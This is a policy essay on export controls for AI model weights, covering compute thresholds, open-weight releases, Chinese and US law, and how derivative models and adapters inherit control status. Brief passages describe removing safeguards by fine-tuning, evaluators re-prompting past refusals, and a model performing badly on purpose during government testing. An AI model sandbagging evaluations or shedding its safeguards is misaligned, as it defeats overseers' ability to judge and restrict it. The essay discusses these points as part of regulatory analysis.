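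Compute may still rank the models of any one year fairly well, as a defender of the threshold could argue, because better methods are available to everyone. A company with thirty times DeepSeek's compute can adopt DeepSeek's methods and train a more capable model. I think this is right, and it fits BIS's stated interest in the frontier. But a threshold based on that ranking has to move. BIS set a fixed number, with a note that could raise it as published models improved but nothing that would lower it as training became more efficient. With each improvement in method, a more capable model could have been trained with 9.9 × 10^25 operations and stayed below the threshold.

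By 2026 the best published models were also close behind the best closed ones. According to the National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, the US government's AI evaluators found in May that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. In July they judged GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, comparable overall to an American model released about six months earlier. These findings don't include total training compute, so they don't test compute as a proxy, but they do indicate that a control on weights can protect a lead of some months. That lead may be worth having if the dangerous ability is new and defenders can use the time to repair their software, but it is worth much less if the adversary can wait.

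Computation at the time of use is a different problem, because none of it counts towards the threshold. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token. The 400-billion-parameter model needs some 8 × 10^14 operations for an answer of 1,000 tokens, and about a hundred times as many if it first works through 100,000 tokens of reasoning. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, tested the effect of longer reasoning on a model with 32 billion parameters that they had fine-tuned on 1,000 worked solutions. Whenever the model was about to stop reasoning, their program appended the word "Wait" to make it continue. Its accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems rose from 50 to 57 per cent without any change to its weights. The set has only thirty problems, so the gain is two more correct answers, but OpenAI had reported the same pattern over a wider range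 for o1.

The same weights can be more or less dangerous depending on how much computing power their holder has. This weakens the threshold, which treats two models trained with the same amount of computing power as equally worrying even if only one was built to reason at length. It also makes states with large data centres a greater concern, since they would get nearly everything out of stolen weights, while a terrorist group with only a few chips would get less than BIS's example implies. If models continue to need heavy computation when they are used, controls on weights will depend more and more on controls on chips.

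Compute thresholds work least well for specialised models. The dangers BIS describes include a model trained on chemical compounds or biological sequences that helps non-experts design weapons. Such models generally need far less training compute than large language models. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 therefore required developers to report models trained mainly on biological sequence data using more than 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the threshold for other models. 4E091 set a single threshold of 10^26 operations, so the kind of model BIS described would very likely have needed no licence.

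A regulator has to choose something it can observe, and compute is useful for deciding which models to examine first. But it is a poor basis for the final decision on whether a particular file may leave the country.

### How the control ended

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but BIS gave companies until 15 May to comply. On 13 May the Commerce Department, by then under President Trump, announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. No company had to apply for a 4E091 licence under threat of penalty, and we have no record of refusals or diversions from which to judge the control.

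The reasons given for ending the rule were mostly about chips. ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* quotes the department's claim that the requirements would have "stifled American innovation" and burdened companies with regulation. The chipmakers Nvidia and AMD had argued that the restrictions could push countries towards Chinese technology. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told a Senate hearing that the rule had signalled to 120 nations that they could not necessarily count on American AI. The European Commission objected that the rule downgraded dozens of countries to second-tier status. Some AI companies had supported the rule, according to Mondaq.

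Rewriting the chip quotas and the list of favoured countries could have met all these complaints while leaving 4E091 in place. Perhaps nobody tried because the control had few supporters with much at stake. It would have restricted transactions that most leading developers avoided anyway, whereas the chip quotas threatened enormous sales. The Commerce Department circulated a draft replacement within government in February 2026 and withdrew it in March. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* describes the draft as concerned with large purchases of chips.

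The rule remained in the regulations but was not enforced, and the law firm Pillsbury says companies have to make their own risk-based decisions about compliance. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, to determine whether the press release announcing the change was itself a rule. The question matters because a federal agency must normally submit its rules to Congress, which can vote to reject them.

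The control on closed weights formally ended on 19 November 2026, when BIS's rule on remote access to chips took effect. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists the provisions it deleted, including the 4E091 entry, the provision on weights produced abroad and the licence exception for firms from the listed countries. In the new rule, BIS says that the old one "has never been enforced", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*. On its web page *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls*, BIS describes the changes as formalising the rescission it announced in May 2025. It does not say there that closed weights had proved harmless or impossible to control.

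### What a rule on weights alone would catch

BIS never enforced 4E091, so its practical effect must be inferred from its terms. Sales of weights to foreign customers, its most obvious target, would have been rare. BIS judged that developers closely guarded their most advanced closed models, and a company that makes its money by charging for access has little reason to give customers a copy.

Hosting abroad is much more common. BIS accepted that American developers might need to store models in foreign data centres to serve customers well. Local hosting can make the service faster, and some customers must legally keep their data in the country, so they can use only a model that runs there. Under 4E091, copying the weights to a foreign data centre was an export even if the same company owned both copies. The exception allowed this for firms from the listed countries, with conditions. It depended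 on where whoever obtained the weights was headquartered and on the security of the facility, and did not require the facility's owner to come from a listed country. On a plain reading, an American company could therefore have rented space from a Brazilian operator, provided the operator never obtained the weights.

This kind of rule works well for hosting because the developer it regulates wants to comply. The developer knows where it is sending the weights, could lose its business if it broke the rule, and can write the security conditions into its contract with the data centre. If a general exception covers individual shipments, the government learns little about them, but it can still require a minimum standard of protection everywhere outside the country.

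Export licensing does little directly to prevent theft, because a foreign intelligence service will not apply for a licence and stealing the file was already a crime. An export rule can help by making copies abroad harder to steal, which was the purpose of the storage conditions. But the weights control set no security standard for copies that stayed in the United States, so a developer's copy in California might have been easier for a hacker to reach than its copy in São Paulo. If theft is the main concern, as much of BIS's reasoning suggests, domestic rules on how developers store their weights would make more sense than export controls.

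Requiring a licence for all foreign staff would let a government decide which of them may handle the weights, but it would also drive away many of the people who make the models. The exemption for permanent employees removed most of that power. A narrower rule might distinguish between working on a model and being able to copy all its weights, since most engineers don't need to copy them. Companies could enforce this distinction with technical controls on their own systems, which would make a nationality test less important.

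The rule did not cover remote use of a model whose weights stay where they are. BIS intended this. It wrote that by focusing on the physical location of weights, it could allow people around the world to keep using even the most advanced models through applications and APIs, on which it imposed no new restrictions. A Brazilian bank that could not receive a model's weights could still have used the model through an API as much as it liked. Even if 4E091 had been enforced, it would not have restricted the foreign access to two Anthropic models that the Commerce Department stopped in June 2026, by what the National Law Review describes as an unpublished letter.

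## Publicly released weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, they become available in every country at once. The developer doesn't know who will download them, so a licensing officer has no recipient to check. There is also no single importing state to ask for consent. A law requiring every state's consent would let any one state block the release for everyone, but if only the states that wanted the model had to consent, the weights would still reach the others.

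### The American exclusion

American export law excludes published material. Under *§ 734.7 Published*, in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, software or technology falls outside the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) once someone has made it available to the public without restrictions on its further dissemination. Posting it on a public website is enough. A company may therefore need a licence to send an unpublished file to one customer in Brazil, but not to publish the same file to the whole world. The exclusion makes sense for a textbook that any library holds, since nobody can keep it from an adversary, but less sense for the act of publication, which may give an adversary something it did not have.

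Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* points out that the exclusion depends on the terms of release. Many developers publish weights under licences that forbid some uses or require very large companies to ask for permission. Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3 under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. A limit on how people may use a model is not obviously a limit on sharing it. But if a developer let anyone download a model and forbade sharing it, the weights would probably remain subject to the regulations.

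The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) kept the exclusion for published weights when it wrote its control on closed weights in January 2025. It knew of no published model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged the best published models weaker than the best closed ones, partly because closed developers did not share their improved methods. It also noted that small research groups could study the safety of published models and that small firms had used them to build many of the leading translation applications. BIS concluded that the benefits of publication outweighed the risks "for now".

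The same rule also exempted closed models trained with less computation than it would take to match the best published model, so the threshold for closed models could rise above 10^26 operations. If a laboratory had published a model that would take 3 × 10^26 operations to match, the threshold would have risen to that number, and from that day a company could have exported a closed model trained on 2 × 10^26 operations without a licence. The company could have made this judgement itself or relied on a technical opinion from the government's AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy.

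A release by a laboratory anywhere in the world could have had this effect. A release in Beijing would have removed an American control on a company in San Francisco, and each stronger release would have raised the threshold further. The scope of the control therefore depended on publishers whom BIS did not regulate. This floating threshold ended with the rest of the weights control, but the general exclusion for published software never depended on it.

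### The encryption disputes

The exclusion also helps BIS avoid a conflict with the First Amendment. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, rules that require official permission to publish. The government learned this when it tried to control encryption. In the early 1990s the State Department treated encryption software as a munition. It allowed the export of Bruce Schneier's book *Applied Cryptography* but required a licence for a disk containing code printed in the book. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, sued after officials told him he needed a licence to publish an encryption program he had written.

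In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to each other, and that the licensing system gave officials too much discretion and applicants too little access to a judge. The court withdrew the ruling a few months later to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules in January 2000, before the rehearing. That April the Sixth Circuit held, in a case brought by the law professor Peter Junger, that the First Amendment protects source code. It sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether the rules were lawful. In October the government again revised its treatment of encryption source code in a rule published in the Federal Register (2000). The rule also let exporters classify some encryption products themselves after notifying the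 export agency.

The disputes changed the rules without producing a final judgment that people have a right to publish encryption code. The government also never gave up its main argument, that it may regulate software for what the software does. In a note that it reprinted in January 2025, BIS still bases its control of encryption software on the software's "functional capacity" and not on any informational value. Published encryption software stays under the regulations unless its source code meets certain conditions. One condition was emailing the government the code's web address or a copy of the code, but since 2021 this has applied only to non-standard cryptography.

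Weights are a harder case than source code for someone who claims a right to publish. Programmers write source code and can learn how a program works by reading it, but nobody writes weights or can learn much by reading them. In this respect they resemble object code, the form of a program that a machine runs, on which the Ninth Circuit panel expressly gave no opinion. But researchers exchange weights to study how models work, and a judge might think a ban on publication restricts that exchange. Even then the government could win. The Sixth Circuit would have allowed a restriction aimed at what code does if it served an important interest and burdened no more speech than necessary. A licensing system with short deadlines and a right of appeal would also stand a better chance than the one Bernstein faced.

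BIS already controls some files even when people post them online. Its definition of "published" makes an exception for files that are ready to load into a 3D printer or similar machine to make a firearm, or a firearm's frame or receiver. An injunction kept such files under the State Department's stricter arms regulations until 26 May 2021, and licence requests go to the Commerce Department from then on (Federal Register, 2021). Similarly, someone can load a weights file into a computer and use it without understanding it. BIS could probably write a similar exception for weights without new legislation, though a court might strike it down.

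### How close published models have come

The argument for controlling public releases rests largely on the fact that a developer cannot take one back. After release, the developer can no longer watch for misuse, ban a user, improve the safeguards on copies already downloaded or withdraw the model, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models. Someone with the weights can often undo the model's training to refuse harmful requests, but AISI's testers did not need to do this with DeepSeek V4-Pro. When it occasionally refused a task, they tried again a few times until it complied.

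This mattered less when published models were far behind closed ones. AISI measured the gap in cyberattack skills with 70 short tasks, some suitable for a novice with a technical background and others for a specialist with more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai published in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks it matched Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before it, though AISI considers these simulations weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. AISI had found gaps of six to ten months for models published between January and September 2025. It probably underestimated the published models slightly, because it did not adapt its methods to get the most out of them. American government estimates of the gap in overall ability are similar, at about six and eight months.

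Published models can also be cheaper to use. AISI estimates that one long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with either Opus model. It based these figures on the developers' advertised prices, so running GLM-5.2 on other hardware might cost an attacker more or less.

Two governments were able to test Kimi K3, a leading model, before its developer published the weights. Moonshot released the model on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. On 23 July the UK's AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published their results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

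One of their tests, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent vulnerabilities in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives a known vulnerability, tries to turn it into a working attack, and earns credit for each stage it reaches. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. The most serious stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. Kimi K3 reached it in none of the 41 tasks, while the most capable closed models reached it in 20 on average. GLM-5.2 never reached it either, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

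The other test simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines. A full attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten attempts, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack once, while the two strongest closed models did so in six and seven attempts out of ten. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

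UK AISI and CAISI turned off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so an ordinary customer would get less help from those models than the scores suggest. The simulated network also has no defenders and no penalty for triggering alarms, and it was deliberately built with a way through. One success in ten attempts supports little more than the evaluators' conclusion, which was only that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended business systems once someone had given it initial access.

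The two assessments give different impressions of the gap. AISI matched GLM-5.2 with closed models from before April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest increases in cyber ability that AISI had seen. Kimi K3's failure to complete any full exploit suggests that published models had not reached that level three months later. The lag may therefore not stay at four to seven months. A longer lag would give defenders more time to repair their systems, but would only postpone the release of a model with the abilities that worry them now.

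### What a restriction would cost

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative would push people towards informal channels and foreign providers that regulators can observe less easily. The best evidence Gomes gives is a network that used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of controlled Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. This confirms that some buyers evade controls, but smuggling is slow and risky, so the controls can still limit supply. Weights are different because one leaked copy can supply everyone. But if the developer never publishes the weights and nobody steals them, there is nothing to smuggle, and users will turn to whatever another laboratory has published. The displacement argument is therefore strongest when a good substitute exists.

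Gomes also notes that keeping weights secret does not stop people from removing a model's safeguards, since researchers have done so through a fine-tuning service that the owner of a closed model sold. But the owner can stop selling the service.

Poorer states could lose the most from controls on published weights. Gomes cites a count that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, of which 30 offered the graphics processors (GPUs) that AI models usually run on. Most other governments cannot train a leading model or rent the equipment to run one at home, but they can download a smaller published model and adapt it on ordinary servers. They can also keep using their copy if access to hosted models is restricted. When the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026, one was unavailable to most of the world for almost three weeks and the other stayed limited to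 approved American institutions, according to the National Law Review. The restrictions would not have interrupted a hospital running a published model on its own machines.

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend published models as a hedge against such orders, though they find this hedge more exposed to politics than commonly assumed. Relying on published models also leaves states dependent on a few publishers for the next version. Alibaba's Qwen family is the base for roughly 40 per cent of new derivative models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, according to the National Law Review. The United Arab Emirates built its K2 Think model on Qwen, and Singapore moved its national model to a Qwen base. If Alibaba stopped publishing, both countries would keep their models but would need another source of improvements.

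Researchers and defenders need weights too. Some of AISI's safety research requires direct access to them. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models to help fend off an attack by OpenAI's models in July 2026. Closed models might have worked as well, but a defender who already has the weights doesn't need a provider's permission during an attack.

### Releases from China

All the leading published models in these British and American tests came from Chinese companies. An American rule requiring a licence to publish a model would not have applied to any of them, so it matters a great deal whether Chinese law covers them.

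China controls technology exports mainly through a catalogue of prohibited and restricted technologies, and a company needs a licence to export a restricted one. In August 2020, while TikTok's Chinese owner was under American pressure to sell the app, the government added several AI techniques for particular uses to the restricted list, including speech synthesis, interactive AI interfaces and personalised recommendations based on data analysis. Neither that version of the catalogue nor the December 2023 revision has an entry for the weights of general language models or a threshold based on training computation.

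The catalogue probably does not cover open releases. Chinese regulations define technology export as a transfer abroad through trade, investment, or economic and technical cooperation. Selling a recommendation algorithm to a foreign company clearly fits this definition, but posting a file for anyone to download fits it poorly, because there is no buyer or partner and the licensing procedure calls for a contract. An official might still argue that a published speech model contains restricted speech-synthesis technology.

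The government could also use the Export Control Law of 2020, which covers goods, technology and services with both civil and military uses, including related technical data. The law allows temporary controls on items not yet on a control list, so Beijing could probably restrict open releases quickly. So far, Chinese companies have been able to keep publishing leading models.

China also has diplomatic reasons to let its laboratories keep publishing weights. On 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot released Kimi K3, President Xi Jinping promised AI cooperation across Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia through a new international organisation, as Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) reports. That promise does not oblige any laboratory to publish its weights. If Chinese models moved clearly ahead of American ones, Beijing might have the same reason as Washington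 to stop the best ones from leaving the country.

### Licence, notice or registry

States could require developers to obtain a licence before releasing a model's weights publicly, to notify all states beforehand, or to record the model in a public registry. Only a licence could stop a dangerous release. Unlike with an ordinary export licence, the licensing officer could not choose the destination or set conditions for the user, and would have to assume that the worst possible user will get the model. The officer would be deciding whether the model should be public at all. A state acting alone could bind only its own developers, and refusing a licence would achieve little if a laboratory elsewhere published an equivalent model the next month.

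A comparison like the one in the floating threshold could keep such a licence narrow. BIS compared closed models with the best published one to decide which to release from control. A licensing agency could similarly compare a new model with those already published before its public release, and intervene only if it would exceed all of them on a specified dangerous ability, such as developing full exploits. Most releases would then need no licence, because they would add little to what attackers already have. The agency would have to run its own tests, since a developer could make the model perform badly on purpose. It would also have to watch for a series of releases that each go slightly beyond the last, because together they could add a great deal.

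A notice to all states suits public release better than a licence does, and the release of Kimi K3 suggests how it could work. Moonshot scheduled the release of the weights for eleven days after the release of the model. Two governments tested the model and published their findings four days before the weights were due, although Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run. A formal notice should therefore come with enough access for proper testing. The developer's government could send it through a shared system like the Cartagena Protocol's clearing-house, but before the weights are released rather than after an approval.

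The states receiving a notice could warn hospitals and banks, speed up software repairs and decide whether to restrict the model's use at home, but they could not block the release. A thirty-day delay would matter little to a company that has spent months on training but would be a nuisance for a university group, so the duty should apply only to the most capable models. The duty would probably also be easier to defend under the First Amendment than a licence, because the developer could publish without anyone's approval. American publishers of encryption code had a duty to notify for two decades, although they could publish as soon as they had emailed the notice.

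A registry would do the least on its own, since recording a model after its release prevents nothing. It would also be unmanageable if it covered every public model. Hugging Face hosted more than two million by 2025, according to Gomes. But a registry limited to models that require notice could hold the developer's name, a digital fingerprint of the file and any government's test results. A ministry without evaluators could then use British or American results.

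For now, the best arrangement is probably to have developers give a few weeks' notice in a public registry before releasing weights, and to require a licence only for models that would surpass the most capable models already published in a dangerous ability. Neither requirement would achieve much unless China joined. China is more likely to accept a notice requirement than a licensing one, because its laboratories could keep publishing.

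## Fine-tuned, merged and compressed models

A legislature has to decide when a derivative inherits the legal status of the model it came from. If the law controlled only a specific weights file, an engineer could train the model for a few more hours and export the result without a licence. But if every altered copy of a controlled model were also controlled, the law would soon cover thousands of files, many of them too weak to be a concern.

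### How engineers alter weights

Full fine-tuning can change every weight in a model, but the model keeps most of what it learned before. NVIDIA, for example, made Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct by fine-tuning a model that Meta had published. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) compared the two models' attention weights, which relate the words of a text to one another, and found their distributions virtually identical.

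An adapter adds trained weights to a model and leaves the original weights unchanged. In the most common kind, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), an engineer takes a square table of weights W, with d rows and d columns, and trains two thin tables, B with d rows and r columns, and A with r rows and d columns. When the model runs, the program uses W + BA in place of W. If d is 8,192 and r is 16, W holds about 67 million numbers, while A and B together hold about 262,000, or 0.4 per cent as many. An engineer can also add BA to W permanently, which produces a file that looks like the product of full fine-tuning.

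Merging combines several models of the same design, most simply by averaging their corresponding weights. It tends to work best when all the parent models are fine-tuned copies of one original. Suppose a weight is w in the original and w + δᵢ in parent i. If each parent has a share aᵢ in the average, and the shares add up to one, the merged weight is w + a₁δ₁ + a₂δ₂ + …. The merged model therefore keeps the original weight in full and adds each parent's change multiplied by its share.

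Engineers also compress models to make them cheaper to run. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) defines quantisation as mapping the weights to a less precise number format. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 reduces the number of values it can take from 65,536 to 16, and shrinks a model with 400 billion parameters from 800 gigabytes to about 200. The model usually becomes slightly less capable. Pruning sets the least useful weights to zero or deletes whole layers, and may leave the rest unchanged. A compressed copy can worry a regulator more than the original because more people can run it. Ansari (2026) observes in *Beyond Training* that compression can give consumer hardware abilities that once required a cloud data centre.

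### Four tests of inheritance

Under a lineage test, the law controls every descendant of a controlled model. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* similarly counts a model as derived if someone made it by processing an existing model instead of training one independently from scratch. Alterations that take little effort don't defeat this test, but descendants stay controlled however much they change. Suppose a company takes the first few layers of a controlled model and trains them to filter spam. The filter would still be controlled, though it has none of the abilities that justified the control. The Cartagena Protocol avoids this problem by excluding offspring that have lost the inserted genes, but a weights file has no comparable section for an inspector to check.

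A content test measures how much of a derivative came from its parent. Under the American de minimis rule, for example, the exporter of a foreign-made product divides the market value of its controlled American content by the value of the finished product. The usual limit is 25 per cent. This works for a machine with an American part because the part's invoice shows its price.

For a model, coverage depends on pricing. Suppose a Brazilian company lawfully buys an American model's weights for $30 million, fine-tunes them and values the product at $100 million. The American share is 30 per cent, so American law covers the product. If the company can justify a value of $150 million, the share falls to 20 per cent and the law no longer covers the product, although no weight has changed. Counting unchanged weights would be no better. A fully fine-tuned model might behave much like its parent even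 though almost every weight has changed at least slightly, while heavy pruning might leave a third of the weights unchanged in a model that barely works.

A compute-based test compares the training operations used to modify a model with those used to train the original. Developers can usually estimate both. But quantisation, pruning and merging need little or no training, so this test cannot distinguish a slightly compressed copy from a ruined one.

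The last option is to measure what the derivative can do. Of the four tests, only this one would both exempt the spam filter and catch a harmless model that someone had trained to be dangerous. It is also the most expensive, so a government could test only a small fraction of derivatives and would need a cheaper way to choose them.

### Further training under 4E091

Under 4E091, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) counted fine-tuning and all other later training towards the threshold of 10^26 operations, so any model made by further training a controlled closed model was also controlled. For example, if a developer fine-tuned a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations using another 10^22, the total rose to 2.0001 × 10^26. A closed model that started below the threshold, at 9.9 × 10^25 operations, would have needed a licence after a fine-tune of 10^24.

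The rule was less clear about compressed models, because BIS defined parameters as values learned during training, and an exporter might have argued that rounded values did not qualify. For weights made abroad, BIS closed this gap with a note that the control included weights modified by "fine-tuning, quantization, or other techniques". It explained that a company could not exempt such a model by training it further on chips outside American control. The entry for weights in general had no matching note, though BIS presumably intended the same result.

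BIS was more lenient towards closed models built on published ones. It left them uncontrolled unless the additional training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 per cent of the number needed to match the most advanced published model, whichever was higher. (The rule's preamble gives the fixed limit as 2 × 10^25, but the regulatory text says 2.5 × 10^25, which is a quarter of the general threshold.)

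Suppose the best published model took 9 × 10^25 operations, and a company in Texas trains it further and keeps the result closed. If the company adds 2 × 10^25, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, which is over the general threshold, but the allowance exempts the model. If it adds 3 × 10^25, it needs a licence. Suppose instead that the best published model took 2 × 10^26 operations and that matching it would take as many operations. A quarter of that is 5 × 10^25, so the company could add 4 × 10^25 and still export the result without a licence.

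BIS wanted to let people adapt published models for useful purposes, and it described the training it permitted as "relatively small". The permitted 2.5 × 10^25 operations is small relative to 10^26, but it is more than seven times what the standard formula gives for DeepSeek V3's entire training. A company could have done that much additional training on a published model, using any data, and sent the resulting closed model to any customer without a licence under 4E091.

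### The European one-third rule

The European Union needed a test of inheritance for a different purpose, to decide who must document a model and manage its risks. The AI Act places these duties on the provider of a general-purpose model but does not specify when someone who modifies a model becomes a provider. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a modifier becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's "indicative criterion" for this is that the modification uses more than a third of the training compute used for the original model.

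A modifier who does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it uses a substitute threshold. This is a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations, and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models. The criterion does not apply to the original provider. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary, any further training by that provider is part of the same model's life cycle and never creates a new model.

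Above the compute threshold, the modifier's duties normally cover only the modification. The modifier must document the changes, adopt a copyright policy for the added data and publish a summary of that data. But if the original model had systemic risk, the European Commission presumes that the new one does too. The modifier must then notify the Commission and meet all the duties for such models.

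The Commission chose a relative threshold to treat large and small models equally, because training a larger model on the same data takes more operations. By the standard formula, training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations, and fine-tuning all its weights on another E tokens takes about 6NE, so the ratio is E/D. A modifier therefore crosses the one-third threshold by using more than a third as much text as the original developer, whatever the text contains.

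Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 12.5 trillion tokens takes 3 × 10^25 operations. Under the one-third rule, anyone who modifies that model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than 10^25 operations. A fine-tune of 10^22 operations is 0.03 per cent of the original training compute and a thousandth of the threshold. It still covers about 4 billion tokens, roughly the length of 40,000 books, which is enough to train the model intensively on one technical field. Fine-tuning on 1,000 worked examples of 5,000 tokens each would take 1.2 × 10^19 operations, or 0.00004 per cent of the original.

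An earlier draft would have covered the 10^22 fine-tune because it set a fixed threshold of about 3 × 10^21 operations, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines*. That is about 3,000 times lower than the threshold the final rule sets for this model. The Commission now accepts that few modifications may meet its criterion and calls it primarily forward-looking. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers only "in exceptional circumstances". Exempting most modifiers is sensible if the main concern is to spare thousands of small firms the paperwork, but it is a poor reason to assume that a smaller fine-tune leaves a model as safe as it was.

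The European criterion also seems to assess each modifier separately. If four firms in turn each added 30 per cent of the original compute, they would add 120 per cent in total, but no single firm would cross the threshold. Under 4E091, BIS would have counted all four contributions together.

### What a small fine-tune can change

Safeguards are the easiest part of a model to change. Ansari concludes that fine-tuning removes the safeguards inside a model, although controls outside it, such as a hosting company's filters, can survive. Ansari also reports that earlier work lists ways to reach advanced abilities while staying under a compute threshold, including fine-tuning a smaller existing model and reusing parts of existing models.

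A small fine-tune can raise ability too. Fine-tuning took the mathematics model of Muennighoff and colleagues from about 27 to 50 per cent on the competition problems, before they made it reason for longer. The usual explanation is that the original model already knew the mathematics and the examples taught it to use what it knew. Adding expertise that the parent lacks appears to be harder. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned a copy for dangerous biological and cyber tasks, and it reported that the copy still fell short of the level it classes as high capability. OpenAI has better methods than most attackers, so the result is reassuring about that model, but a stronger parent might not be as safe.

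If this is right, the danger of a small fine-tune depends much more on what the parent model could already do than on how much computation was added. This favours a lineage test for fine-tunes of a dangerous parent, because an attacker may need very little training to make use of its abilities. Where the parent is harmless, it favours a capability test, since most fine-tunes will also be harmless and the few dangerous ones won't be those that used the most computation.

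### Testing for common ancestry

A lineage rule can be enforced only if someone can show that one model descends from another. Developers often leave the parent model out of the documentation, and a file's digital fingerprint changes with any alteration. Researchers have therefore looked for traces of the parent that remain after a model is modified.

*Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) compares models' weights directly to test whether the models are related. Most language models consist of blocks that each add a correction to the running state of the computation. For every block, Thakur and Khoury multiply the tables of weights together to get one square table. Training produces a strong diagonal in this table in any such model, so they subtract the diagonal's average and compare what remains. Related models score near 1 and unrelated models near 0.

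The scores perfectly separated related from unrelated pairs across 97 pairs from two collections of small models. The related copies included some with 70 per cent of their weights pruned. The method also correctly classified ten public models of the LLaMA-2 design, three as related and seven as unrelated. Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can reorder and rescale its internal units without changing its answers. These changes weakened or defeated simpler comparisons of weights but did not affect the new score.

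Regulators cannot infer a low error rate from perfect scores on small samples. The method calls two models related if they score higher than every independently trained model in a comparison group. With n models in the group, the chance of a false match is at most 1 in n + 1, provided the models are independent and comparable. A group of seven therefore guarantees only that the chance is at most one in eight. Guaranteeing 1 per cent would take 99 independent models with the same number of layers and the same width, and few designs have that many.

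The method has other limits that matter for a licensing rule. It can show that two models share an ancestor but not which came first, so an investigator would also need dates or training records. It works only on models with the same depth and width, so it cannot compare a copy with the original if even one layer has been deleted. It also treats a student model trained from fresh weights as unrelated to its teacher.

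An inspector who can only send prompts to a model can still test whether it is related to a source model by looking for shared mistakes. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) selects multiple-choice questions that the source model consistently and confidently gets wrong, and that unrelated models rarely get wrong in the same way. In one illustration with 40 selected questions, a related model gave the source's answer to 39 and an unrelated one to 10. Across 770 pairs drawn from 56 public models, the method found 87.8 per cent of related pairs and wrongly matched 1 per cent of unrelated ones.

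If descendants are rare, a 1 per cent false positive rate can mean that most flagged models are not descendants. If an agency screened 10,000 models, of which 100 descended from a controlled one, it would find about 88 of them and wrongly flag 99 others. Zhang and colleagues also assume that nobody has altered the suspect model or its interface to evade the test, but a smuggler might well do so.

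Investigators may also identify a model's family but not its exact parent. *TokenPrint* (2026) compares the words that models rank as most likely in response to 250 fixed questions. For each fine-tuned model in one group, it narrowed the possible parents to a few related models, but had difficulty telling which was the actual parent. This is a serious problem if a company has published one model and kept a close relative secret, because only descendants of the published model would be lawful.

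A dispute from July 2025 suggests how contested findings about a model's ancestry would be. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* reported an unusually close match between Huawei's Pangu model and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied having built Pangu on another company's model. Most pairs of models in the comparison had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7, so background similarity was also high. A result like this is a good reason to demand the developer's training records, but not enough to prove an export violation. Regimes should mainly require developers to declare a model's parents and keep those records, and use ancestry tests to check for false declarations.

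### An adapter without its base model

Suppose a firm in Boston trains an adapter that makes a 400-billion-parameter model much better at finding software vulnerabilities, then sells only the adapter to a customer in São Paulo who already has the base model. The adapter might occupy about 3 gigabytes.

None of the tests gives a useful answer for an adapter by itself. The file contains none of the parent's weights, so it has no inherited content to measure. Its training took a trivial share of the compute. Its ability can't be measured because it can't run without a base model. Even its ancestry is hard to establish, since Thakur and Khoury's method needs complete blocks of weights.

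If the base model had been published, 4E091 would not have controlled the adapter, because training the adapter took far fewer than 2.5 × 10^25 operations. The answer would have been less clear for a closed base trained with at least 10^26 operations. The entry covered parameters "for" a model trained at that scale, and the numbers in an adapter are learned values for such a model. On that reading, the firm would have needed a licence to send the adapter to a customer who lawfully held the far more valuable base. A lawyer could also have argued that only the adapter's own training counted, and BIS never had to decide the question.

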